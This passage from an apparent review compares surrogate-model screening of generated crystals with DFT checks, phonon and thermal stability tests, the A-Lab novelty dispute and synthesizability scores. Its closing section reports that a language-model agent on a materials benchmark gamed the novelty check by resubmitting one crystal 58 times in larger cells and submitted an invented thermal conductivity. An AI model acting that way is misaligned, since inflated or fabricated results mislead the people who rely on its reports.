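The result for substitution is more surprising. CHGNet's average error was lowest there, at 47 meV/atom, compared with 139 for random filling and 154 to 156 for the two diffusion models. Yet the filter raised the stable share only from 9.2% to 15.2%, less than half of what the benchmark implies. A likely reason is that half of the substituted crystals lie within 85 meV/atom of the hull, where an error of 47 often changes whether a crystal is judged stable. Randomly filled structures have a median hull distance of 409 meV/atom, so most of them are easy to reject even with a much larger error. Competition between similar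 substituted crystals on the shared hull may also have reduced the number counted as stable.

Szymanski and Bartel suspect that the diffusion models often produce crystals unlike CHGNet's training data, and the large errors support this. FTCP shows the opposite result, perhaps because its crystals stay close to known compounds. Only 10 of its 500 unfiltered crystals were stable, so the true base rate could be as high as 3.6%. That would raise the expected figure to about 18%, still below 22.4%.

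The filter cut the number of DFT calculations needed per stable crystal from 50 to about 4.5 for FTCP, from 71 to 13 for random filling, and from 11 to 6.6 for substitution. A group using substitution would therefore need only about 40% fewer DFT calculations to find the same number of stable crystals.

The same study shows that a confirmed property is little evidence of stability. When Szymanski and Bartel targeted a band gap of about 3 eV, 61.4% of FTCP's crystals had a DFT gap within 0.5 eV of the target, but only 3.0% were stable. Substitution produced fewer crystals in that range (37.2%), but 15.2% of its crystals were stable. For randomly filled structures, keeping only those that the property predictor CGCNN placed between 2.8 and 3.2 eV raised the share within 0.5 eV of the target from 11.2% to 21.4%, so nearly four in five of the selected crystals were still outside that range under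 DFT.

### ST2M: checking the most extreme predictions

Junchi Liu and colleagues built ST2M, a generator that takes a space group and a list of symmetry sites to occupy. A diffusion model then fills in the elements, the cell and any coordinates that symmetry leaves free. The lists come either from the training data or from new combinations of sites. The team generated 9,760 crystals from each kind of list and relaxed them with CHGNet. The median energy drop was 2.46 eV/atom for the known lists and 3.24 eV/atom for the new ones. Many relaxations therefore started very far from any energy minimum, where potentials such as CHGNet are least reliable.

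CHGNet placed 2,449 and 1,458 of the relaxed crystals at or below the hull. The team sent the 70 lowest from each group to DFT, all with predicted hull distances of about −0.13 eV/atom or lower:

| | Known site lists | New site lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent to DFT | 70 | 70 |
| Complete results | 55 | 38 |
| Negative formation energy | 49 | 32 |
| Within 0.2 eV/atom of the hull | 24 | 10 |
| At or below the hull | 16 | 5 |

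A margin of 0.13 eV/atom is about twice CHGNet's average error on Matbench Discovery, yet more than three-quarters of the completed crystals were unstable. Selecting the lowest predictions favoured those with large errors, as it did for CliqueFlowmer's best 100 crystals.

The formation energies confirm that CHGNet's errors were large, averaging 0.768 eV/atom for the new site lists and 2.426 eV/atom for the known ones. Without five outliers, the second figure falls to 0.648, which means those five were wrong by about 20 eV/atom on average. Separating even the most strongly bound solids into single atoms takes only about 9 eV/atom, so some of these calculations must have broken down. The remaining error of 0.65 eV/atom is still ten times CHGNet's usual error and five times the margin the shortlist was supposed to have, though Junchi Liu and colleagues take the remaining agreement as support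 for screening with the surrogate.

Four of the 21 confirmed crystals also look doubtful. They have DFT hull distances between −0.8 and −3.3 eV/atom, and all contain a lanthanide (neodymium, promethium or gadolinium). The lowest, GdPdPb, has a formation energy of −3.89 eV/atom, about the same as gadolinium oxide, which is implausible for a compound of three metals. The values for PmTl are inconsistent. A formation energy of −0.384 eV/atom and a hull distance of −2.528 eV/atom would put the hull at +2.14 eV/atom, but a hull never rises above zero. Wrong reference energies for the lanthanides could explain some of these values. Without the four crystals, 17 of the 93 are stable, or 18%.

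### LLEMA: property limits

In *LLEMA* (Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes crystals for a task such as finding wide-gap semiconductors. The program scores each proposal and includes good and bad examples in the next prompt. It takes property values from the Materials Project when a proposal matches an entry there, and otherwise predicts them with the surrogate models ALIGNN and CGCNN.

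Abhyankar and colleagues ran DFT on 150 candidates from four tasks, which covered energy-harvesting materials, wide-gap semiconductors, solar absorbers, and materials that couple sound and light. Of these candidates, 144 (96%) met the limits of their task. This is the highest rate among the checks in this section, but the limits are much easier to meet than a stability requirement. For example, one limit for energy-harvesting materials is a dielectric constant between 10 and 8,000.

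By LLEMA's own surrogates, most crystals that met the limits in three of these tasks were not even metastable:

| Task | Met the property limits | Also within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide-gap semiconductors | 33.6% | 22.4% |
| Solar absorbers | 22.9% | 4.8% |
| Energy harvesters | 63.5% | 3.2% |
| Sound–light coupling | 26.3% | 0.8% |

Abhyankar and colleagues also report that predicted hull distances agreed with DFT in 96% of cases. They used Quantum ESPRESSO with "default parameters", which doesn't fully specify the calculations. The program has no default energy cutoff, and by default it computes a single energy without relaxing the crystal. They also don't describe how they built the hull, and their energies wouldn't be comparable with the Materials Project's unless they had recalculated the competing phases. Any candidates taken directly from the Materials Project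 would also make the test easier, because it would compare DFT values with earlier DFT values.

A second test added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every surrogate prediction, and 141 of 150 new candidates still met the limits. Noise of that size matters for a hull distance in eV/atom but is negligible for a dielectric constant of 10 or more.

### Guided diffusion: when relaxation changes the answer

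De Lambilly and colleagues steered MatterGen towards a chosen geometry, such as copper atoms with four phosphorus neighbours. At each denoising step, they estimated the finished crystal, measured how far it was from the target, and moved the atoms to reduce the difference. They then used the potential GRACE to estimate each unrelaxed crystal's distance from the hull, and kept those within 0.2 eV/atom.

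The DFT check used random subsets, which avoids the bias of a top-ranked shortlist. The paper gives energy errors but not the number of crystals that stayed within the limit. For copper–silicon–phosphorus crystals, GRACE's average error was 13 to 14 meV/atom in three of the four subsets, far too small to move many crystals across the 0.2 eV/atom limit.

In the fourth subset, with four phosphorus neighbours, the average error was 235 meV/atom across 201 crystals, and GRACE's energies were nearly always too low. When de Lambilly and colleagues relaxed the same crystals with DFT, the gap shrank to 21 meV/atom. Full relaxation would therefore keep most of these crystals, including many that a check using single-point energies would reject. De Lambilly and colleagues also saw the clearest benefit from guidance for this target, where the final yield of suitable crystals rose from 11.9% to 16.3%.

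The results differed for boron, where the target was a dense form. GRACE's average error was 60 meV/atom at the generated geometry and 152 meV/atom against the relaxed DFT energies. Relaxation removes the constraint on volume, so the crystals could move away from the density that the guidance had imposed. A low energy after relaxation would then be weak evidence about the dense structure the team wanted.

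### The results side by side

The table adds four checks from earlier sections. It leaves out de Lambilly and colleagues, who give no pass rate.

| Study | Surrogate | Crystals sent to DFT | Test under DFT | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNoME, from structures | Its own networks | Networks' picks, last round | Stable | Over 80% |
| GNoME, from formulas | Its own networks | Networks' picks, last round | Stable | 33% |
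| Zeni and colleagues | None | 1,024 generated crystals | Below the largest hull | 3% |
| Zeni and colleagues | None | The same crystals | Within 0.1 eV/atom of it | 75% |
| Szymanski and Bartel | CHGNet | 500 approved new crystals per source | At or below the hull | 4–22% |
| Junchi Liu and colleagues | CHGNet | 140 lowest predictions, 93 completed | Negative formation energy | 87% |
| Junchi Liu and colleagues | CHGNet | The same crystals | At or below the hull | 23% |
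| Abhyankar and colleagues | ALIGNN, CGCNN | 150 that met the limits | Property limits | 96% |
| Kuba and colleagues, band-gap task | M3GNet | 100 lowest predictions per method | Stable, unique and novel | 0–15% |
| Xu and colleagues (PLaID++) | eSEN | Approved crystals in a sample near the hull | At or below the hull | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues (PLaID++) | eSEN | Approved crystals in the same sample | Within 0.1 eV/atom | 93% |
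| Prakash and colleagues | UMA | Mostly random within set categories | Within 0.1 eV/atom | 94% |
| Kang and colleagues | ORB-v3 | 100 highest-ranked | On the Materials Project hull | 98% |
| Kang and colleagues | ORB-v3 | The same crystals | With Alexandria's phases added | 52% |

Ranking these studies by the last column would put LLEMA near the top and Szymanski and Bartel near the bottom, but the ranking would be almost useless for comparing the surrogates because the results also depend on the test used, as the paired rows show. Junchi Liu and colleagues' result drops from 87% to 23% when the test changes from formation energy to hull distance, with the same crystals and the same DFT calculations.

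Formation energy is the weaker test because it ignores competing compounds. Any crystal strictly below the hull has a negative formation energy, so the 81 ST2M crystals that passed this test include all 21 stable ones. Only about one in four of the 81 were stable.

The confirmation rate depends as much on which crystals are checked as on how stability is defined. Rates for a good potential's top 100 candidates, a random sample and a weak potential's most extreme predictions are not comparable, even when the definition of stable is the same. A high rate can also be due to a good generator rather than the surrogate. If 58% of substituted crystals lie within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull before any screening, a screen that raises the share to 70% has added little.

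The acceleration factor is a better comparison because it accounts for the base rate. It ranges from 1.7 for substitution to 11 for FTCP in Szymanski and Bartel's study, and is about 30 for Kang and colleagues' ORB-v3 shortlist on the fuller hull. Most of the other studies don't report an unscreened rate for the same test. For example, Junchi Liu and colleagues did not run DFT on any of the 19,380 crystals outside their shortlist, so we can't tell whether CHGNet's 23% is much better than choosing at random from ST2M's output.

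## What a density-functional confirmation leaves unsettled

A crystal passes a DFT check if its energy is low enough at absolute zero, in one approximation, with every atom on the site the generator gave it. Chemists make most inorganic solids in hot furnaces, where the outcome depends on the difference in free energy between the crystal and its competitors, roughly

$$\Delta G(T) \approx \Delta E + \Delta F_{\text{vib}}(T) - T\,\Delta S_{\text{conf}}$$

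A hull distance includes only the energy difference $\Delta E$, which is itself subject to DFT error. It leaves out $\Delta F_{\text{vib}}$, the free-energy contribution from atomic vibrations, and $\Delta S_{\text{conf}}$, the configurational entropy, which grows with the number of ways different elements can share the same sites. Even the crystal with the lowest free energy may never form if the starting powders react to give something else first.

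### Rechecking 894 materials reported as stable

*Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these tests, starting with 894 crystals that CAMD, an automated DFT search, had reported as stable in 2022. All were within 1 meV/atom of the PBE hull.

| Stage | Crystals left |
| --- | --- |
| Reported as stable | 894 |
| Without 142 rare-earth compounds | 752 |
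| Without two cells with overlapping atoms | 750 |
| Without 72 duplicates | 678 |
| Without 75 crystals already in the Materials Project | 603 |
| Within 1 meV/atom of a more complete PBE hull | 298 |
| Dynamically stable according to a learned potential | 166 |
| Within 1 meV/atom of a SCAN hull | 109 |
| Given priority for synthesis | 25 |

The cuts from 894 to 603 are weak evidence of whether the predictions were right. An and colleagues chose to leave out the rare-earth compounds because DFT energies for them are uncertain. Of the 75 crystals already in the Materials Project, 59 are experimental structures, so they are the best evidence in the study that CAMD could find real compounds.

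The largest real loss, from 603 to 298, came from adding competing phases that the original hulls lacked. VBr₅, for instance, lies on the hull built from the Materials Project's vanadium bromides, but 29 meV/atom above the hull that also includes CAMD's own VBr₃ and VBr₄. The hulls that An and colleagues call complete contain only the Materials Project's October 2022 release and the CAMD crystals. Adding Alexandria's phases would probably remove more of the 298, as it did for ORB-v3's top 100.

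Each later stage tested only the crystals that passed the previous one, so the procedure can detect false positives but not false negatives. A crystal that PBE wrongly placed above the hull never reached the SCAN calculation.

### Errors in DFT's own energies

PBE estimates the unknown part of the energy from the electron density at each point and how steeply it changes there. SCAN also uses the electrons' kinetic energy at each point, which helps it treat different kinds of bond correctly. r²SCAN is a revised version that converges more easily. An and colleagues cite earlier work in which SCAN roughly halved PBE's error in formation energies. They also recalculated the competing phases with SCAN, so that each comparison used the same approximation throughout.

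Of the 166 crystals that reached this stage, 57 dropped out. For example, PBE places NiCl₃ on the hull, while SCAN places it 109 meV/atom above. Experiments support SCAN, since NiCl₂ is the only stable nickel chloride that chemists have observed. For BaI₂, PBE favours a hypothetical cubic structure over the known one by 9 meV/atom, while SCAN favours the known one by 14. An and colleagues picked these examples, though, and don't count how often experiment agrees with each approximation. Their limit of 1 meV/atom is also strict. A crystal 5 meV/atom above the SCAN hull fails, although chemists have made many compounds that lie higher.

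A better surrogate wouldn't have caught the NiCl₃ error, because even a potential that reproduced PBE perfectly would put NiCl₃ on the hull, and a PBE calculation would confirm it.

*VibroML* (Gouvêa and Rignanese, 2026) describes a much cruder failure. Its search for low-energy structures of lithium fluoride, using the learned potential MACE-OMAT-0, found cells with atoms jammed together at energies up to 14 eV/atom below the starting structure. DFT put the lowest of them about 15 eV/atom below. Both energies are unphysical, probably because the fixed approximation that replaces each atom's inner electrons in DFT breaks down at very short distances. MACE-OMAT-0 had learned this flaw from its DFT training data, whereas the older MACE-MP, whose data lie mostly near energy minima, correctly predicted that the atoms repel. A DFT check would have confirmed these cells, but a sensible minimum-distance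 filter should reject them.

### Phonons and imaginary modes

A DFT relaxation stops when the forces on the atoms vanish, which happens at saddle points of the energy as well as at minima. For example, if symmetry places an atom exactly midway between two neighbours, their forces on it cancel and the relaxation leaves it there, even if a small displacement toward either neighbour would lower the energy.

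To find such ridges, researchers calculate the crystal's phonons, the patterns in which its atoms vibrate together. They relax the crystal tightly, build a block of several unit cells, move one atom by about 0.01 Å and compute the forces on all the atoms. Repeating this for every distinct atom and direction gives a matrix of stiffnesses,

$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 E}{\partial u_i\,\partial u_j}$$

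where $u_i$ is the displacement of one atom along one axis. Dividing each entry by $\sqrt{m_i m_j}$, with *m* the atomic masses, gives a matrix whose eigenvalues are the squared frequencies $\omega^2$ of patterns that repeat identically in every cell. Longer patterns need an extra phase factor.

If $\omega^2$ is positive, the energy rises as the atoms move along the pattern, and they return. If it is negative, the energy falls and the atoms keep moving away. The frequency is then the square root of a negative number, so the mode is called imaginary. Plots show imaginary frequencies as negative ones. A crystal without imaginary modes is dynamically stable, whatever its hull distance.

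Numerical noise can also produce small imaginary frequencies, so most studies set a tolerance. For a single oxygen atom on a spring, −0.1 THz corresponds to a force of only about 0.0000065 eV/Å when the atom moves 0.01 Å, and −1 THz corresponds to a force a hundred times larger. An and colleagues accepted no imaginary modes. Gouvêa and Rignanese accepted frequencies down to −1.5 THz if fewer than 2% of the modes were soft.

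### How many generated crystals have imaginary modes

Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *PhononBench*, calculated phonons for 133,838 crystals from seven generators. The average share of dynamically stable crystals was 32% at their standard tolerance of −0.1 THz. (*VibroML* quotes an older figure of 25.8%.) The average was 19% at −0.001 THz and 64% at −1 THz, and the tolerance also changes the ranking:

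| Generator and training set | Stable at −0.001 THz | Stable at −0.1 THz | Stable at −1 THz |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MatterGen, Alexandria subset | 41.0% | 57.9% | 88.2% |
| MatterGen, MP-20 | 24.6% | 45.1% | 79.2% |
| DiffCSP, MP-20 | 27.2% | 43.9% | 80.3% |
| CrystalFlow, MP-20 | 16.8% | 40.1% | 82.6% |
| LLaMA2-70B, MP-20 | 21.7% | 32.5% | 57.8% |
| CrystalFormer, MP-20 | 11.6% | 15.5% | 30.6% |
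| CrystaLLM (small), MP-20 | 3.0% | 14.4% | 58.6% |

Among the models trained on MP-20, DiffCSP does best at the strictest tolerance, MatterGen at the standard one and CrystalFlow at the loosest. Asking for a property can lower the rate further. Han and colleagues found that 41% of MatterGen's crystals were stable when they asked for a band gap of 0.5 eV, but only 19% when they asked for 4.5 eV.

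Han and colleagues did not screen these crystals by hull distance first, so the rates don't apply to a DFT-approved shortlist. Of the 298 crystals that An and colleagues found on the PBE hull, 187 (63%) had no imaginary modes. Thermodynamic and dynamical stability are only loosely related. In PhononBench, 53% of crystals with negative formation energies were dynamically unstable, compared with 67% of those with positive ones.

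All of these phonons come from learned potentials, MatterSim in PhononBench and MACE-MP-0 in the recheck. Han and colleagues checked MatterSim against DFT phonons for 120 generated crystals. With a cutoff of −0.1 THz, it classified 95% of the stable crystals and 26% of the unstable ones as stable. On an earlier benchmark of about 10,000 materials, it classified 25% of the unstable crystals as stable. PBEsol DFT calculations did the same for 24% of them, judged against the same reference, so some of this error is no worse than the disagreement between two versions of DFT.

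Han and colleagues report that MatterSim was the most accurate of three potentials in the 120-crystal test, at 89.9%, but their other figures don't support this. The published rates fit 43 stable and 66 unstable crystals, of which MatterSim classified 41 and 49 correctly, or 83% overall. The same calculation gives 89% for eSEN-30M-OAM, which matches its published accuracy. MatterSim is still about seven times faster.

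Most generated crystals are unstable, so these errors can inflate the measured stability rates. If MatterSim's error rates in the 120-crystal test applied to MatterGen's output, a measured rate of 45% would correspond to a true rate of about 28%. The same error rates can't hold for every generator, because CrystalFormer's measured rate of 15.5% is below MatterSim's false-stable rate in that test.

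In the recheck, MACE-MP-0 predicted no imaginary modes for 187 crystals. On the earlier benchmark, it classified 95% of stable crystals as stable, but also 27% of unstable ones. At those rates, about 38 of the 187 would have imaginary modes under DFT.

A few successful DFT phonon calculations can't rule out errors of this size. *Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model* reports DFT phonons for six generated crystals, and all six were stable, as the learned potential had predicted. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 40%.

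### What to do with an unstable crystal

Distorting a crystal along an imaginary mode lowers its energy, so a crystal that fails the test may be close to a stable structure. VibroML looks for that structure by distorting the crystal along its unstable modes, relaxing the results with a learned potential, and generating new candidates from those lowest in energy. Gouvêa and Rignanese tried this on 40 compositions for which Alexandria listed only one crystal, highly symmetrical and above the hull. For BaYScGeO₆, the search lowered the energy by 139 meV/atom, enough to change whether many crystals are classed as stable. Rejecting every crystal with an imaginary mode would therefore lose some good compositions.

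When the structures found for four known compounds were relaxed again with DFT, their energies mostly changed by less than 1 meV/atom and none turned into a different phase, so the potential had found the right geometries. Its energies were less reliable. The ground state of HfO₂ is 48.5 meV/atom below the cubic structure according to MACE-OMAT-0, but 95.1 meV/atom below it according to DFT. In one phase of CsPbI₃, DFT relaxation lowered the energy by a further 20 meV/atom, making that phase the most stable of those found.

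These calculations checked energies and geometries. Gouvêa and Rignanese consider DFT phonon calculations for hundreds of large, low-symmetry cells beyond the program's scope, so the conclusion that the new structures are dynamically stable still depends on learned potentials.

### Crystals that need heat

Some real materials have imaginary modes in phonon calculations at absolute zero. Cubic HfO₂ is unstable at that temperature but exists at extremely high temperatures, because its atoms move back and forth across the energy ridge between distorted structures and their average positions are symmetrical. A phonon calculation at absolute zero does not include this motion.

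An and colleagues therefore also simulated all 298 crystals for a nanosecond with MACE-MP-0, at 1,000 K, or at 500 K for those that melted. They looked for sudden changes in energy and in the distances between atoms, and 252 crystals came through. The two tests disagreed on 107 of the 298 crystals:

| | Survived heating | Changed on heating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No imaginary modes | 166 | 21 |
| Imaginary modes | 86 | 25 |

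The phonon result only weakly predicted which crystals would survive the simulation, since 89% of those without imaginary modes survived, against 77% of those with them. An and colleagues kept only the 166 that passed both tests. The 86 discarded crystals that survived despite having imaginary modes probably include some that would exist at room temperature.

Surviving a nanosecond of simulation doesn't prove that a material is stable either. Many transformations take far longer, and the simulation kept the cell's shape and size fixed, which can suppress transformations that need the cell to change.

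A material's distance from the hull also changes with temperature. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction*, compare two oxides with almost the same hull distance at absolute zero, LaNb₃O₉ at 31 meV/atom and LaGaO₃ at 33. On heating, LaNb₃O₉ moves closer to the hull and LaGaO₃ moves away from it. A screen with a limit of 30 meV/atom would have rejected both, although chemists have made them.

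### Atoms that share sites

In many real crystals, two elements share one set of sites at random. DFT needs a definite element on every site, so a predicted compound can be an ordered version of a known disordered material.

This is the main point in the dispute over A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that mixes and heats powders, measures the product by X-ray diffraction and revises the recipe. In 2023 its developers reported making 41 of 58 predicted compounds in 17 days, and 43 after human intervention. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the diffraction patterns and concluded that none of the compounds was new. Of the 36 that A-Lab counted as full successes, they found fault with 35, some for several reasons:

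| Problem | Compounds, of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| Model fits the diffraction pattern very poorly | 18 |
| Model differs from the predicted structure | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Compound already on record | 3 |

In the predicted crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, magnesium and nickel occupy separate sites, which would produce an extra diffraction peak near 21°. The measured pattern lacks this peak and looks like that of rock salt with the two metals mixed at random. MgO and NiO mix at any ratio, and the cell edge shrinks steadily from 4.214 Å for pure MgO to 4.172 Å for pure NiO. The reported edge of 4.203 Å corresponds to nickel making up about 26% of the metal atoms, close to the 25% in Mg₃NiO₄. Leeman and colleagues conclude that A-Lab made a known solid solution, but add that another route might still produce the ordered compound.

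The entropy of mixing helps explain the result. If three magnesium atoms and one nickel atom share the metal sites at random, the entropy per metal atom is $-k_B(0.75\ln 0.75 + 0.25\ln 0.25)$, or $0.56\,k_B$. Half the atoms are metals, so at 1,000 °C mixing lowers the free energy by about 31 meV/atom relative to the ordered crystal. An ordered crystal less than 31 meV/atom below the disordered one at absolute zero would be less stable than the disordered one at that temperature, and its hull distance would not show this.

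Sometimes diffraction can't show whether a compound is ordered or disordered. Five of the compounds were lead–antimony oxides with part of the antimony replaced by another metal, and chemists had described disordered versions in the 1980s. Tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons, so X-rays barely distinguish them. For the tin compound, a known disordered oxide plus some tin dioxide fits the pattern well. Leeman and colleagues argue that the simpler explanation should be preferred unless someone demonstrates the ordering. But they had to reconstruct the data from published plots, and they say their own fits aren't definitive.

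In Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction*, the A-Lab team acknowledges that others had raised concerns about both the novelty of its materials and its identification of them. According to a summary in Briefly's *Author correction*, a manual re-analysis, which other scientists then reviewed, upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. The team also clarified that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science. In the team's view, the re-analysis answers the charge that A-Lab misread its samples, but the clarification concedes much of the charge that it discovered nothing. Neither side's argument concerns whether the DFT energies of the ordered cells were right.

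MatterGen's one synthesised compound, TaCr₂O₆, raised the same question. Zeni and colleagues had asked the model for a bulk modulus of 200 GPa and measured 169 GPa, within 20% of the target. They reported that the structure matched the prediction except that tantalum and chromium shared sites. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt objected in 2025 that the disordered oxide was a known compound and that MatterGen's training data contained it. However, the journal paper assesses novelty with a structure matcher that allows for this kind of disorder, and the measured stiffness is valid whether or not the compound is new. But making a known disordered oxide is weak evidence that the model can find new crystals.

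### Whether a recipe exists

A stable, ordered crystal still needs a recipe, and a hull distance says nothing about which powders to mix. Schlesinger and colleagues score recipes with a weighted sum,

$$\Gamma = 0.16\,\Delta G_{\text{rxn}} + 0.56\,C_1 + 0.28\,C_2$$

Here $\Delta G_{\text{rxn}}$ is the free energy of the reaction that forms the target, and $C_1$ compares it with that of the most favourable rival product of the same powders. $C_2$ measures how readily the target reacts with leftover powder. Lower scores are better. LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ are almost equally far from the hull, but their recipes score 102 and 40 meV/atom because the powders for LaNb₃O₉ tend strongly to form LaNbO₄ instead. Of 2,495 published oxide recipes, 92% scored below 100 meV/atom.

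They then generated 2,673 new oxides and relaxed them with CHGNet. Only 40% lay within 100 meV/atom of the hull, and 16% also had a recipe that scored below 100. DFT calculations on 100 of the crystals showed that CHGNet's energies were 25 to 35 meV/atom too low on average, so the true shares are probably smaller.

Four published models that predict whether a crystal can be made were mostly far more generous:

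| Model | Predicted to be synthesizable |
| --- | --- |
| PU-CGNF | 77% |
| SynCoTrain | 72% |
| PU-CGCNN | 50% |
| SynthNN | 14% |

Chemists could hardly ever make crystals more than 200 meV/atom above the convex hull, yet PU-CGNF classified 56% of them as synthesizable and SynCoTrain 66%. Failed syntheses are rarely published, so these models learn from known compounds and a large pool of unlabeled hypothetical ones. Their developers mostly measured recall on known compounds, which would be perfect for a model that approved every crystal.

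SynthNN approved 14% of the crystals (377), close to the 16% that met both thermodynamic limits, but the two groups are largely different. It approved about 40% of the crystals that met both limits, and these made up fewer than half of its approvals. It approved only a quarter of the 136 crystals on the hull. All four models agreed on just 14% of the crystals, half approvals and half rejections.

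The thermodynamic limits also don't settle whether these crystals can be made, since nobody has tried to make them. The recipe score covers only recipes with two solid starting materials and leaves out diffusion and nucleation rates. A less conventional recipe could work even if every recipe on the list scores badly.

### Discoveries by language-model agents

Language-model agents can now run a whole search, which makes it easy to measure the gap between computing a crystal and synthesizing it. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, agents look for new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, for use between stacked layers of computer chips. A successful crystal needs a thermal conductivity above 20 W/(m·K), a dielectric constant below 10, adequate stiffness and dynamical stability. The listed criteria don't include distance from the convex hull, so a crystal could meet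 them all and still have a strong tendency to decompose.

Seven models found over 500 such crystals between them. Each agent also had to write a recipe for depositing its material as a thin film, and a language model graded the recipes against criteria from specialists in thin films, who also checked the grading. The company gives the verdicts for four models:

| Model | Critically flawed | Worth trying but unlikely to work | Plausible |
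| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

The flawed recipes usually had no reasonable way to form the desired phase. The low score reflects the quality of the recipes, and a specialist might find a better route to some of the same crystals.

The number of computed discoveries can also mislead. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating cells, and the benchmark's novelty check didn't recognise the duplicates. StructureMatcher should have caught them, because it compares the smallest repeating cells. In another run, the same model made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity. Discovered Materials is now trying to make the only crystal with a plausible recipe.
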